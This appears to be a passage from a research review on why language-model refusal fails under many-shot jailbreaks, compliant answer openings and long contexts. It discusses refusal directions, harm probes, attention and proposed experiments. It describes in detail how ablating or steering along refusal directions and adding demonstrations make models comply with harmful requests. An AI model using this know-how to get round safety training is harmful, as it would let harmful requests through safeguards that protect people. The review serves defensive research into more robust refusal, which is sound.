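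*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports an even clearer separation between recognising harm and refusing in small open models when the answer already had a compliant opening. With such an opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A probe at the end of the request gave the harmful requests it answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless requests.

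As Kwon points out, the opening couldn't have changed this score. The model's activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so words after the request can't change the activity at the request's tokens.

Demonstrations, by contrast, come before the request, so they can change the activity at every token of the request, including whatever represents harm. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* has the same limitation, because its argument that the early signal survives also relies on the added text coming after the request. These results therefore can't establish that a model still recognises harm after many demonstrations. Yin and colleagues' results are more relevant, but their pooled figures don't separate out the cases with demonstrations.

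Recognition and action may also be less separate than Kwon's main result suggests. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. The harm score partly predicted which requests it refused, with an accuracy measure of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that represents harm more strongly may therefore resist a misleading context better, though 70 requests are too few to be confident.

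Kwon's probe seems to detect more than alarming words, because it gave an average score of only 0.21 to harmless requests that sound dangerous. But it scored harmful requests from the same benchmark at 0.49, compared with 0.97 for requests worded like its training data. A low score could therefore mean that the model doesn't represent the harm, or that the probe fails on unfamiliar wording. A low score after demonstrations would be ambiguous in the same way.

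### How a direction can steer without being the whole mechanism

Kwon also looked for a single component that produces refusal and didn't find one. Removing any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left all refusals intact, as did removing all attention in a middle layer. Removing much more made the model produce gibberish rather than comply. In the 70 cases with a weaker opening, the best single direction distinguished refusal from compliance with a score of 0.73, while a probe using all directions reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that no small set of directions, layers or attention heads causes refusal in these models. MLP neurons and finer-grained features remain untested.

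This finding can be reconciled with that of Arditi and colleagues because the experiments removed different things. Arditi and colleagues removed a direction everywhere, regardless of which components had written to it. Kwon removed one attention head or layer at a time, and tested directions mainly by adding them to restore refusal. If many heads write to the same direction, removing the direction will stop refusal, while removing any one head will have no effect. Kwon's main model also refused every ordinary harmful request, so removing a head that contributed modestly might not have changed the refusal rate. Deng and colleagues found their safety heads under conditions that had already weakened refusal, where small contributions are easier to see.

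A direction can control refusal without carrying the whole refusal signal. Suppose a model refuses when its total signal is at least 3, and a harmful request produces signals of 2, 1 and 1 along three directions. Removing the strongest direction leaves a total of 2, so the model complies. Adding 3 along any of the directions makes the model refuse a harmless request. The strongest direction would therefore pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests while supplying only half the signal. If the model needed a total of only 2 to refuse, it would still refuse after losing any one direction, so removing them one at a time would make each look unimportant.

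The same example suggests how context could stop refusal without erasing the refusal signal. If demonstrations reduced every signal by 30%, the total would fall from 4 to 2.8, just below the threshold of 3. The model would comply even though most of the refusal signal remained, and a monitor could still detect that signal. This is one way to read Yin and colleagues' finding that activity fell but didn't disappear.

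Steering can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's normal mechanism. In one of Kwon's tests, replacing the activity at the start of the answer with an average from harmful requests restored refusal every time. But an average from harmless requests did the same, so the replacement only disrupted the compliant answer. Adding a harm direction throughout the answer had a more specific effect, restoring refusal for 48% of requests, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size.

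Kwon got better results with a richer intervention, which took the average difference between the model's activity when it refused and when it complied, and added it to the first half of the answer. This restored refusal for 74% of new requests, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The single harm direction apparently captures only part of what the model uses to refuse. Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering as a change of prior concerns how behaviour shifts, so it doesn't settle which signals the model normally uses.

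### Training several routes to refusal

If refusal fails because it relies too heavily on one signal, a model with several independent signals should be harder to disrupt. Coalson and Hong tested this by building such models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026). In each of ten training rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, remove it along with all the directions found earlier, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them. On harmless requests, they leave the directions in place and train the model to stay close to its original predictions.

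With all ten directions removed, the resulting 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests. Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison version, removing only the newest direction in each cycle, so it could still rely on the older ones. With all ten removed, this version gave harmful answers to 97% of requests.

The 1% figure is limited evidence of robustness, because the last training cycle taught the model to refuse with exactly those ten directions missing. Coalson and Hong ran a more demanding test, using six kinds of altered request that played no part in the training, on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The average rate of harmful answers ranged from 11% to 48% before the training and from 0.5% to 4.6% afterwards.

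The extra training data could explain some of this improvement. But on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing all the earlier directions during training gave a rate about five times lower than removing only the newest one. Since the two versions differed only in this, how a model organises refusal seems to matter as well as how many refusals it trains on.

Coalson and Hong also measured how the altered requests affected each direction in the Llama 3 model. The alterations weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but different kinds of alteration weakened different directions most, so some always stayed active. The last five were barely active on any requests, so the model doesn't really have ten working refusal directions, and whatever lets it refuse without them may not be a direction.

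The new training had a modest advantage over other defences. Its average rate of harmful answers was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for the best alternative, a difference just short of statistical significance. It also made some models refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 2 went from answering 72% of them to 46%, and Llama 3 from 98% to 92%.

None of the six kinds of altered request used demonstrations. This kind of training should help if demonstrations weaken only one or two refusal signals. It may help much less if they weaken all of them at once, for example by changing whether the model represents the request as harmful.

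### Does the request lose attention?

The remaining possibility is that the model doesn't attend to the request enough. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) tested this on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their tests included demonstrations. In every attention head, they added up the attention from the last input token to the harmful request, then divided it by the attention to the same request without the surrounding text.

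Any added text takes some of each head's attention, so the request's share inevitably declines. If a request has 20 tokens and all tokens have equal attention scores, adding 180 tokens of any content cuts the request's share from 100% to 10%.

Hu, Chen and Ho partly controlled for length by replacing some of the surrounding text with placeholder tokens. As they put more of the real text back, the models gave more harmful answers and attended less to the request. They report this pattern for demonstrations and for other kinds of surrounding text. But real text may draw more attention than a row of identical placeholders even when it is harmless. Harmless demonstrations of the same length would have been a more informative comparison.

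They then tried to reverse the effect by *sharpening* attention, which means using a temperature below 1 when converting attention scores into weights. On inputs that had all produced harmful answers, again including some with demonstrations, sharpening reduced the rate of harmful answers from 100% to an average of 51%, ranging from 28% for Gemma to 75% for Mistral. Ordinary answers got only slightly worse, with a judge preferring them to an older model's answers 80.7% of the time, down from 83.2%.

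However, sharpening increases whichever attention weights are already large, so it doesn't necessarily restore attention to the request. Suppose a head divides its attention between one request token and one other token. If the request token's score is higher by 1, it gets 73% of the attention, and a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 88%. If its score is lower by 1, the same temperature reduces its share from 27% to 12%. Hu, Chen and Ho acknowledge that sharpening could therefore make a model miss the harmful request altogether, which would also reduce harmful answers.

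Another problem is that every input had already produced a harmful answer, so almost any disturbance could only lower the rate. A rival defence that randomly changes the input lowered the rate further, to 29%, but damaged ordinary answers much more.

### Attention and influence

Even an accurate measurement of attention might not show what influences the answer. A token's contribution to refusal also depends on whether its value vector points in a relevant direction, so a token with a small attention weight can contribute more than one with a large weight. Information about the request can also reach the last token indirectly, through other tokens that attended to the request in earlier layers. And an average over all heads includes many that may have no role in refusal.

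Kwon's experiments show that the amount of attention on a piece of text can be a misleading measure of its influence on the answer. When the answer had a compliant opening, Kwon stopped the next few tokens from attending to it, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same total amount of attention from other parts of the input had no visible effect, with refusals at 1%.

The opening's influence probably isn't specific to safety. In a pretrained version of the same model, which had no safety training to override, blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly through ordinary text continuation, not by suppressing a refusal mechanism. The experiment used no demonstrations, but they could work the same way if they also set a pattern for the model to continue.

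Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that the surrounding text both draws attention away from the original request and adds information that works against refusal in some heads. The team divided each head's contribution to refusal between the tokens of the request and those of the surrounding text. The request's tokens contributed about equally to the early heads that lost activity and the middle-layer heads that gained it, but the surrounding text pushed the two groups in opposite directions.

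This view fits the earlier finding from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that harmful wrappers drew away about as much attention when the model refused as when it complied. Attention loss often accompanies failed refusals, but there is little evidence that it causes them.

### Is length enough to explain the failures?

Long inputs could weaken refusal without any learning from demonstrations, by spreading attention more thinly or by making the request harder to interpret. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested this without demonstrations, using 100 harmful requests and 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the input stated the harmful request outright, 100% of responses were safe with no added context, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Much of the decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%.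 The other 14 models averaged 97% with 64,000 tokens.

Length had a larger effect when the models had to infer the harmful aim from separate pieces of information. With no added context, 52 to 60% of responses were safe, depending on the kind of inference. This fell to between 40 and 46% with 16,000 tokens of added context and was about the same with 64,000.

The models could usually infer harmless aims from similar pieces of information, so an inability to connect the pieces doesn't explain the result. They often seemed to work out the user's aim without treating it as a reason to refuse. But they refused more often when given more time to reason, and their written reasoning suggests that this was partly because they recognised harmful intent more often. So in some cases the models probably understood what the user wanted but didn't recognise it as harmful.

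The figures for requests stated outright may also overstate how safe the models are. The paper counts an attempt as successful only if the response fully carries out the harmful aim, so a model that overlooked the request in a long document could appear safe. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that length alone usually disables refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues saw much larger changes after adding random tokens, perhaps because random text disrupts a model more than ordinary text does, or because their models had to carry out tasks with software tools.

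The topic of the demonstrations mattered a great deal for Claude 2.0, and the position of a refusal example mattered for Llama 3.1, so length can't be the whole explanation for either model.

Context length is a more serious alternative explanation for some newer models. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 10.7% of harmful requests after 256 demonstrations. In the long-context study, the same model gave harmful responses to 11% of requests with 16,000 tokens of context and 9% with 64,000, without any demonstrations. The two studies used different requests and scoring, and placed the request differently, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, a compliance rate of about 10% after many demonstrations is not, by itself, evidence that this model learned anything from them.

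## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Several explanations can predict the same compliance rate, and some don't compete because they answer different questions. Bigelow and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis: a system's behaviour, the procedure that produces it, and the mechanism that carries out the procedure.

The task-inference explanation is about what the model computes, namely an estimate of which task the context sets. The explanations based on attention heads and the refusal direction are about how the network computes it. Gaps in safety training would explain why the network came to work that way. All of these could be true of one model, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others. For example, a model might infer the task "answer everything" through function-vector heads that weaken its refusal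 signal, because its safety training used mostly direct questions.

### Where the explanations conflict

Varying the content of the examples at a fixed length would separate task inference from the idea that length alone weakens refusal, because only task inference predicts that content matters. Reordering the examples would separate it from the idea that a model just continues the latest text, because task inference adds up evidence, and the total is the same in any order. The claim that post-training lowers only the prior would be wrong if training also changed the ceiling or how much each demonstration counts.

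In-context learning might stop a model from recognising harm, or the model might still recognise harm but not act on it. These explanations conflict only if they are about the same kind of context. *HARC* (2026) measured separate internal readouts of harm and refusal for three kinds of altered request. One kind lowered the refusal readout and left the harm readout intact, another lowered the harm readout and raised the refusal readout, and the third lowered both. None of the three was a series of demonstrations, so it is still unclear which explanation applies to in-context learning.

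| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Result that would refute it | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model infers a task | At equal length, demonstrations of compliance weaken refusal more than harmless text does | Harmless text has the same effect | Partly, with conflicting results |
| The model continues the latest pattern | The same examples have a different effect in a different order | Order makes no difference | Partly, by moving one refusal example |
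| Safety training covers some tasks thinly | Adding a task to the safety data restores refusal on that task | Refusal still fails on tasks that the data covers well | Partly, but few studies control the data |
| The same heads carry harmless tasks and compliance | Removing the heads reduces both | Removing them reduces only one | No |
| The refusal signal weakens, but the model still recognises harm | After demonstrations, the refusal readout falls much more than the harm readout | The harm readout falls just as far | Partly, mostly without demonstrations |
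| The request loses attention | Refusal weakens only when attention to the request falls, and restoring attention restores refusal | Refusal weakens with no loss of attention | Partly, without harmless demonstrations for comparison |
| Post-training lowers only the prior | The ceiling and the weight of each demonstration stay the same | Either one changes | Partly, on one pair of models |

### Demonstrations against harmless text of equal length

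The most useful missing comparison is between demonstrations of compliance and harmless text of the same length. A researcher could put the same harmful requests after short and long versions of each kind of text, and record for each request whether the model complied and its harm and refusal readouts at the end of the input.

The results below are invented to show what the real ones might look like. Both readouts are scaled so that a harmful request alone averages 100 and a harmless request alone averages 0.

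| | Short context (4 examples) | Long context (128 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of compliance | 2% comply; harm 97, refusal 94 | 45% comply; harm 86, refusal 52 |
| Harmless questions and answers | 1% comply; harm 98, refusal 96 | 10% comply; harm 88, refusal 80 |

With harmless examples, the longer context raises compliance from 1% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by 11. If length multiplied the odds equally after demonstrations of compliance, the rate would rise from 2% to 18%. It rises to 45%, so the content of the extra demonstrations must also matter, which would support task inference over an account based only on length. A rate of 18% would count against task inference, because the added demonstrations would have had no more effect than the same amount of harmless text.

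The harm readout falls by about the same amount in both rows, so length probably causes that drop. The refusal readout falls by 42 points after demonstrations of compliance and by 16 after harmless examples. The demonstrations therefore seem to weaken the refusal signal while the model still recognises harm. If the harm readout had fallen to 40 after the demonstrations of compliance and stayed at 88 after the harmless examples, a failure to recognise harm would be a better explanation. If the two rows had matched throughout, the most likely cause would be that any long text draws attention away from the request, which the researcher could check by measuring attention directly.

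This design doesn't separate task inference from continuing the latest pattern, because the latest examples in the top row also show compliance. To separate them, the researcher could mix 64 examples of each kind and vary which come last. The design also doesn't test whether thin safety training is the cause, since every cell uses the same model. A row of ordinary prose would also help, because harmless questions and answers still show an assistant that answers everything it is asked.

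No published study appears to have run the full experiment, but several have run parts of it. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* ran much of the behavioural half, using 50 harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 models, harmless or even meaningless text raised compliance about as much as harmful demonstrations of the same length. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also reports that long, harmless contexts reduce refusal much faster than they reduce general ability, although when the models stopped refusing, they did not always successfully give a harmful answer.

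The Llama result is weaker evidence against task inference than it first appears, because the main comparisons used an instruction that itself encouraged harmful answers. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly kept refusing until the context approached its maximum length. The adversarial instruction may already have set the task, so that any long text only had to weaken the model's resistance to it. Repeating the comparison without that instruction would be an easy way to test this.

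*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* found more support for task inference. Compliance rose when a larger share of the demonstrations was harmful and when the harmful ones were more severe, and length alone would not predict either effect. The paper treats harmless demonstrations as evidence against compliance, but their effect may be weaker than that, because a lower share of harmful demonstrations can simply mean fewer of them.

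Chen and colleagues ran part of the internal half on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded activity at the last token of the input and plotted it on two axes chosen to capture the main differences between harmful and harmless requests presented alone. As they increased the number of harmful demonstrations from 1 to 16, the activity for the same harmful request moved steadily from the harmful side to the harmless side.

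The paper's main comparison has no harmless demonstrations of equal length, so adding any questions and answers could have caused the movement. The movement also doesn't match behaviour very closely. The Qwen model's activity had crossed to the harmless side by 16 demonstrations, but its compliance at 32 demonstrations was only 22% by one of the paper's two figures, so crossing over was evidently not enough to stop most refusals.

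Chen and colleagues explain the movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each demonstration changes the model's activity much as a training step on that example would:

shift ≈ −(η/N) × (sum of the N demonstrations' effects)

Here η is the step size. This account describes how the network adapts, so it is compatible with task inference. But the formula divides by N, so the shift is an average, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind would barely change it. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the effect grows with more demonstrations, unless η grows too.

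### Removing the heads that carry tasks

To test the shared-circuit hypothesis, a researcher would identify a chat model's function-vector heads using only harmless tasks, then replace their outputs with averages. They would measure compliance after harmful demonstrations, accuracy after harmless ones, and refusal with no demonstrations.

If removing the heads lowered both compliance and accuracy, and removing the same number of random heads changed neither, that would be the first direct evidence for the hypothesis. If accuracy fell but compliance did not, something other than these heads must cause the compliance. If removing the heads also made the model refuse more often without demonstrations, the heads could be suppressing refusal in general rather than transmitting anything from the examples.

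Patching would test whether the outputs of these heads are enough to weaken refusal. The researcher would copy the outputs from a run with demonstrations of compliance into one with harmless demonstrations, then check whether refusals fall.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) offers a good template for the harmless half. It studied two abstract patterns, ABA and ABB, in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. Adding a function vector built from 29 attention heads let the model follow the patterns without demonstrations, with 86% accuracy on one and 88.5% on the other. A random vector of the same size gave 0% and 0.5%. The paper also tested the vector with other groups of heads removed, which can show which later steps its effect depends on. For refusal, the same design could distinguish heads that carry a compliance signal from heads that act on it.

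A fall in compliance could also mean that the model can no longer write a harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that, after some of their weights were pruned, two Qwen models no longer gave more harmful answers as demonstrations accumulated. But pruned models also produced broken and off-topic text. The harmless tasks should therefore include some with long answers, since a model can stay accurate on one-word answers after losing the ability to write a coherent paragraph.

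It would also help to record the refusal readout alongside behaviour after each removal, as *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* did. If the readout recovered but the model still complied, the removed heads would have affected the readout without controlling whether the model refused. Researchers should remove function-vector heads in smaller groups too, so that the opposing effects reported in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* can't cancel out.

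### Predicting a shift before measuring it

If steering and demonstrations add in log odds, a researcher should be able to predict how far steering will move the compliance curve. From Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the number of demonstrations at which compliance becomes more likely than not is

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

As before, m is the steering strength and γ is the weight of the evidence. Positive m means steering towards compliance.

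Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the crossover comes at (6/0.5)², or 144 demonstrations. Steering towards refusal with m = −1 moves it to 256, and m = −2 should move it to 400. The researcher would fit the formula to the results without steering and with m = −1, then publish the predicted crossover for m = −2 before measuring it.

A rival account could fit the first two results equally well. Steering might make each demonstration count for less, cutting γ from 0.5 to 0.375 at m = −1 and to 0.25 at m = −2, which would put the crossovers at 256 and 576. The two accounts also differ in what they predict without demonstrations. If the effects of steering and demonstrations are additive, steering makes compliance less likely even then, while a change in γ would have no effect.

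Bigelow and colleagues made predictions of this kind for yes-or-no questions, but real refusals are harder to measure. At log odds of −8, a model complies about once in 3,000 attempts, so estimating the rate takes many samples. Comparing the scores of a refusing and a complying first word would take much less compute, but it would have the same problem as the original test, because additivity might follow just from how scores combine. The researcher would need to judge whole answers, at least near the crossover, where fewer samples are enough.

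Steering strength also has to stay moderate. The pattern Bigelow and colleagues found held for strengths between −3 and 3 on some question sets, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers.

Part of this test has been run on real refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) steered a one-billion-parameter chat model along its refusal direction while it responded to 3,212 altered harmful requests. Without steering, the model failed to refuse 48.4% of the time, according to an automatic judge. Steering two standard deviations away from refusal raised this rate to 74.1%, and the same distance towards refusal lowered it to 21.4%. The log odds of failing to refuse rose by about 1.1 in the first case and fell by about 1.2 in the second, so the effect on them was close to linear.

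That is roughly what the formula predicts for steering alone. However, the rates are averages over requests that the model treated very differently, and averaging can hide departures from the formula. The experiment also didn't vary the number of demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether the two effects add.

### Comparing a model before and after safety training

Arora and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but post-training includes more than safety examples, and the other parts can change refusal too. Chang and colleagues tested three released versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The judge's non-refusal rate on altered harmful requests was 25% after supervised training, 39% after preference training and 43% after the final reinforcement learning, which added no safety data. Comparing the first and last versions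 of such a model would mix the effects of safety training with those of the training that followed.

A cleaner experiment would start from one pretrained checkpoint and train it twice, once with safety examples and once with the same amount of harmless data. The researcher would then fit each version's compliance curve and compare three things:

- **The prior.** If safety training changes only this, the curve moves to the right, and enough demonstrations bring compliance back to its old ceiling.
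- **The learning rate.** If each demonstration counts for less, the same number of examples adds less to the log odds of compliance wherever the curve starts.
- **The circuit.** If safety training changes how the network uses the demonstrated task, heads that carry it in one version may have little effect when the researcher patches their outputs into the other.

A third version could test the thin-coverage explanation, which the other experiments here do not test. Its safety data would cover every task except one, such as summarising harmful documents. If refusal failed on summaries in this version but not in the version with complete data, the gap in the data would be the cause. If it failed equally often in both, a conflict between following instructions and avoiding harm would be a better explanation.

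The experiment would need models of more than one size, because supervised training changed the prior more slowly in the larger of Arora and colleagues' toy networks. The same amount of training could completely change a small model's prior but leave a larger model's mostly intact.

### Errors in the measurements

These experiments all depend on measurements that can go wrong, especially the harm readout. Chang and colleagues built a harm direction for models from 75 pretraining runs, using the difference of means at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of the 75, the identity of that token explained at least 97% of the variation in the readout, so the readout mostly measured how the instruction ended rather than whether it was harmful. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

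In the two-by-two experiment, this mistake would probably lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the model still detected the harm. Demonstrations don't change the last token of the request, so the readout would probably stay steady as more were added. Matching the wording and endings of the two sets of instructions would reduce the risk. Adding more varied training examples may not be enough, since Kwon found that a probe trained on mixed sources wrongly flagged 64% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 12%.

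Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Researchers can check by steering along the probe's direction and seeing whether refusal changes, but the steering may be unrealistically strong. In the Gemma experiment on abstract patterns, the function vector was 25 times as strong as the heads' normal combined output, which a real prompt is unlikely to produce.

Random directions of the same size are a useful control, but one or two are not enough. In Kwon's test, the harm direction restored refusal for 48% of requests, while individual random directions restored it for anywhere from 0% to 60%. A researcher who tried only a random direction at the top of that range would have dismissed the harm direction's effect as a generic disturbance.

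Ablation can also miss components that matter. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) removed up to 20 attention heads linked to refusal in each of three models, and each model lost at most one of its 39 to 50 refusals. Interfering with the same layers in other ways did weaken refusal, so the removed heads may still contribute to it. Other heads may do the same job or take over when some are missing. Son and colleagues similarly treat their own ablations as evidence about one measured direction, not as a map of the whole refusal circuit.

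Refusals are also hard to score after many demonstrations. A search for stock refusal phrases counts broken text as compliance, and a judge that looks for harmful content may count text that an incoherent model merely repeats from the demonstrations, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* points out. Both errors could grow with the number of demonstrations, so measured compliance could rise even if the model complied no more often.

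Such errors can be large. Chang and colleagues used a judge that put their models' average non-refusal rate at 52.8%. The judge had missed many refusals, and the corrected estimate was 27.8% after two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand. In the two-by-two experiment, people should label some answers from every cell, because a judge that gets worse in long contexts would distort the comparison more than one that is equally wrong everywhere.

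### Would another training run give the same answer?

Most of the evidence on fragile refusal comes from single models, and researchers usually attribute a model's failures to its data and safety training. Chang and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2026. For each of 25 collections of pretraining text, they took three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of the 3,212 altered requests and measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which requests got past refusal.

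| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the pattern of failures almost as much as using different data. Even runs from the same seed agreed only slightly better, at 0.844, so tiny differences in how the hardware calculates seem enough to change which requests fail. The most effective of 91 ways of altering a request stayed the most effective in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

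The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, although the uncertainty on that figure is wide. Pretraining runs also differed enough that comparing one model from each of two datasets ranked the datasets in the wrong order 23% of the time.

Chang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of twelve of the models, which came from three pretraining runs on one dataset. In all twelve, removing the model's own refusal direction raised its non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 22–30% to 80–98%, so the general finding of Arditi and colleagues held in every run. But the directions from different runs were nearly perpendicular, and removing another run's direction had almost no effect. Separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates, and when the researchers first rotated one model's activity to match another's, the other run's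 direction worked in 11 of 12 cases.

The strength of the refusal signal also explained part of the difference between runs. For each request, Chang and colleagues set one model's activity along its own refusal direction to the level seen in a model from another run. Over 12 pairs, this closed about half the gap between the agreement expected across runs and within a single run. Assigning the same levels to the wrong requests made the models agree less than before.

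The result depended heavily on the layer and token chosen for the intervention. On the first three pairs, the procedure closed 48% of the gap at the last token in layer 13 but only 3% at a nearby token in layer 11. Yet removing the refusal direction found at that point in layer 11 at least doubled non-refusal in 10 of the 12 models. A researcher who tried only layer 11 would have concluded that the refusal signal had little to do with which requests fail.

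These models are small, come from one family and share most of their training recipe, although the gap between runs persisted when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data. The researchers also didn't vary the number of demonstrations, so nobody knows whether compliance curves differ between runs as much as responses to particular requests do. Larger models might be more consistent, but checking would take a lot of compute. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 GPU-hours for pretraining one seven-billion-parameter model.

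In research on in-context learning, repeated findings on one model are not independent. Ackerman and Panickssery, Arora and colleagues, Bigelow and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all relied heavily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the product of one pretraining run. Results from one model can provide a counterexample, such as Ackerman and Panickssery's evidence that fine-tuning can flatten the curve, but they can't establish which heads carry compliance, or at what layer demonstrations act, in chat models generally. Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models, so researchers could run small versions of several of these experiments on models from many pretraining runs before trying them on one large model.
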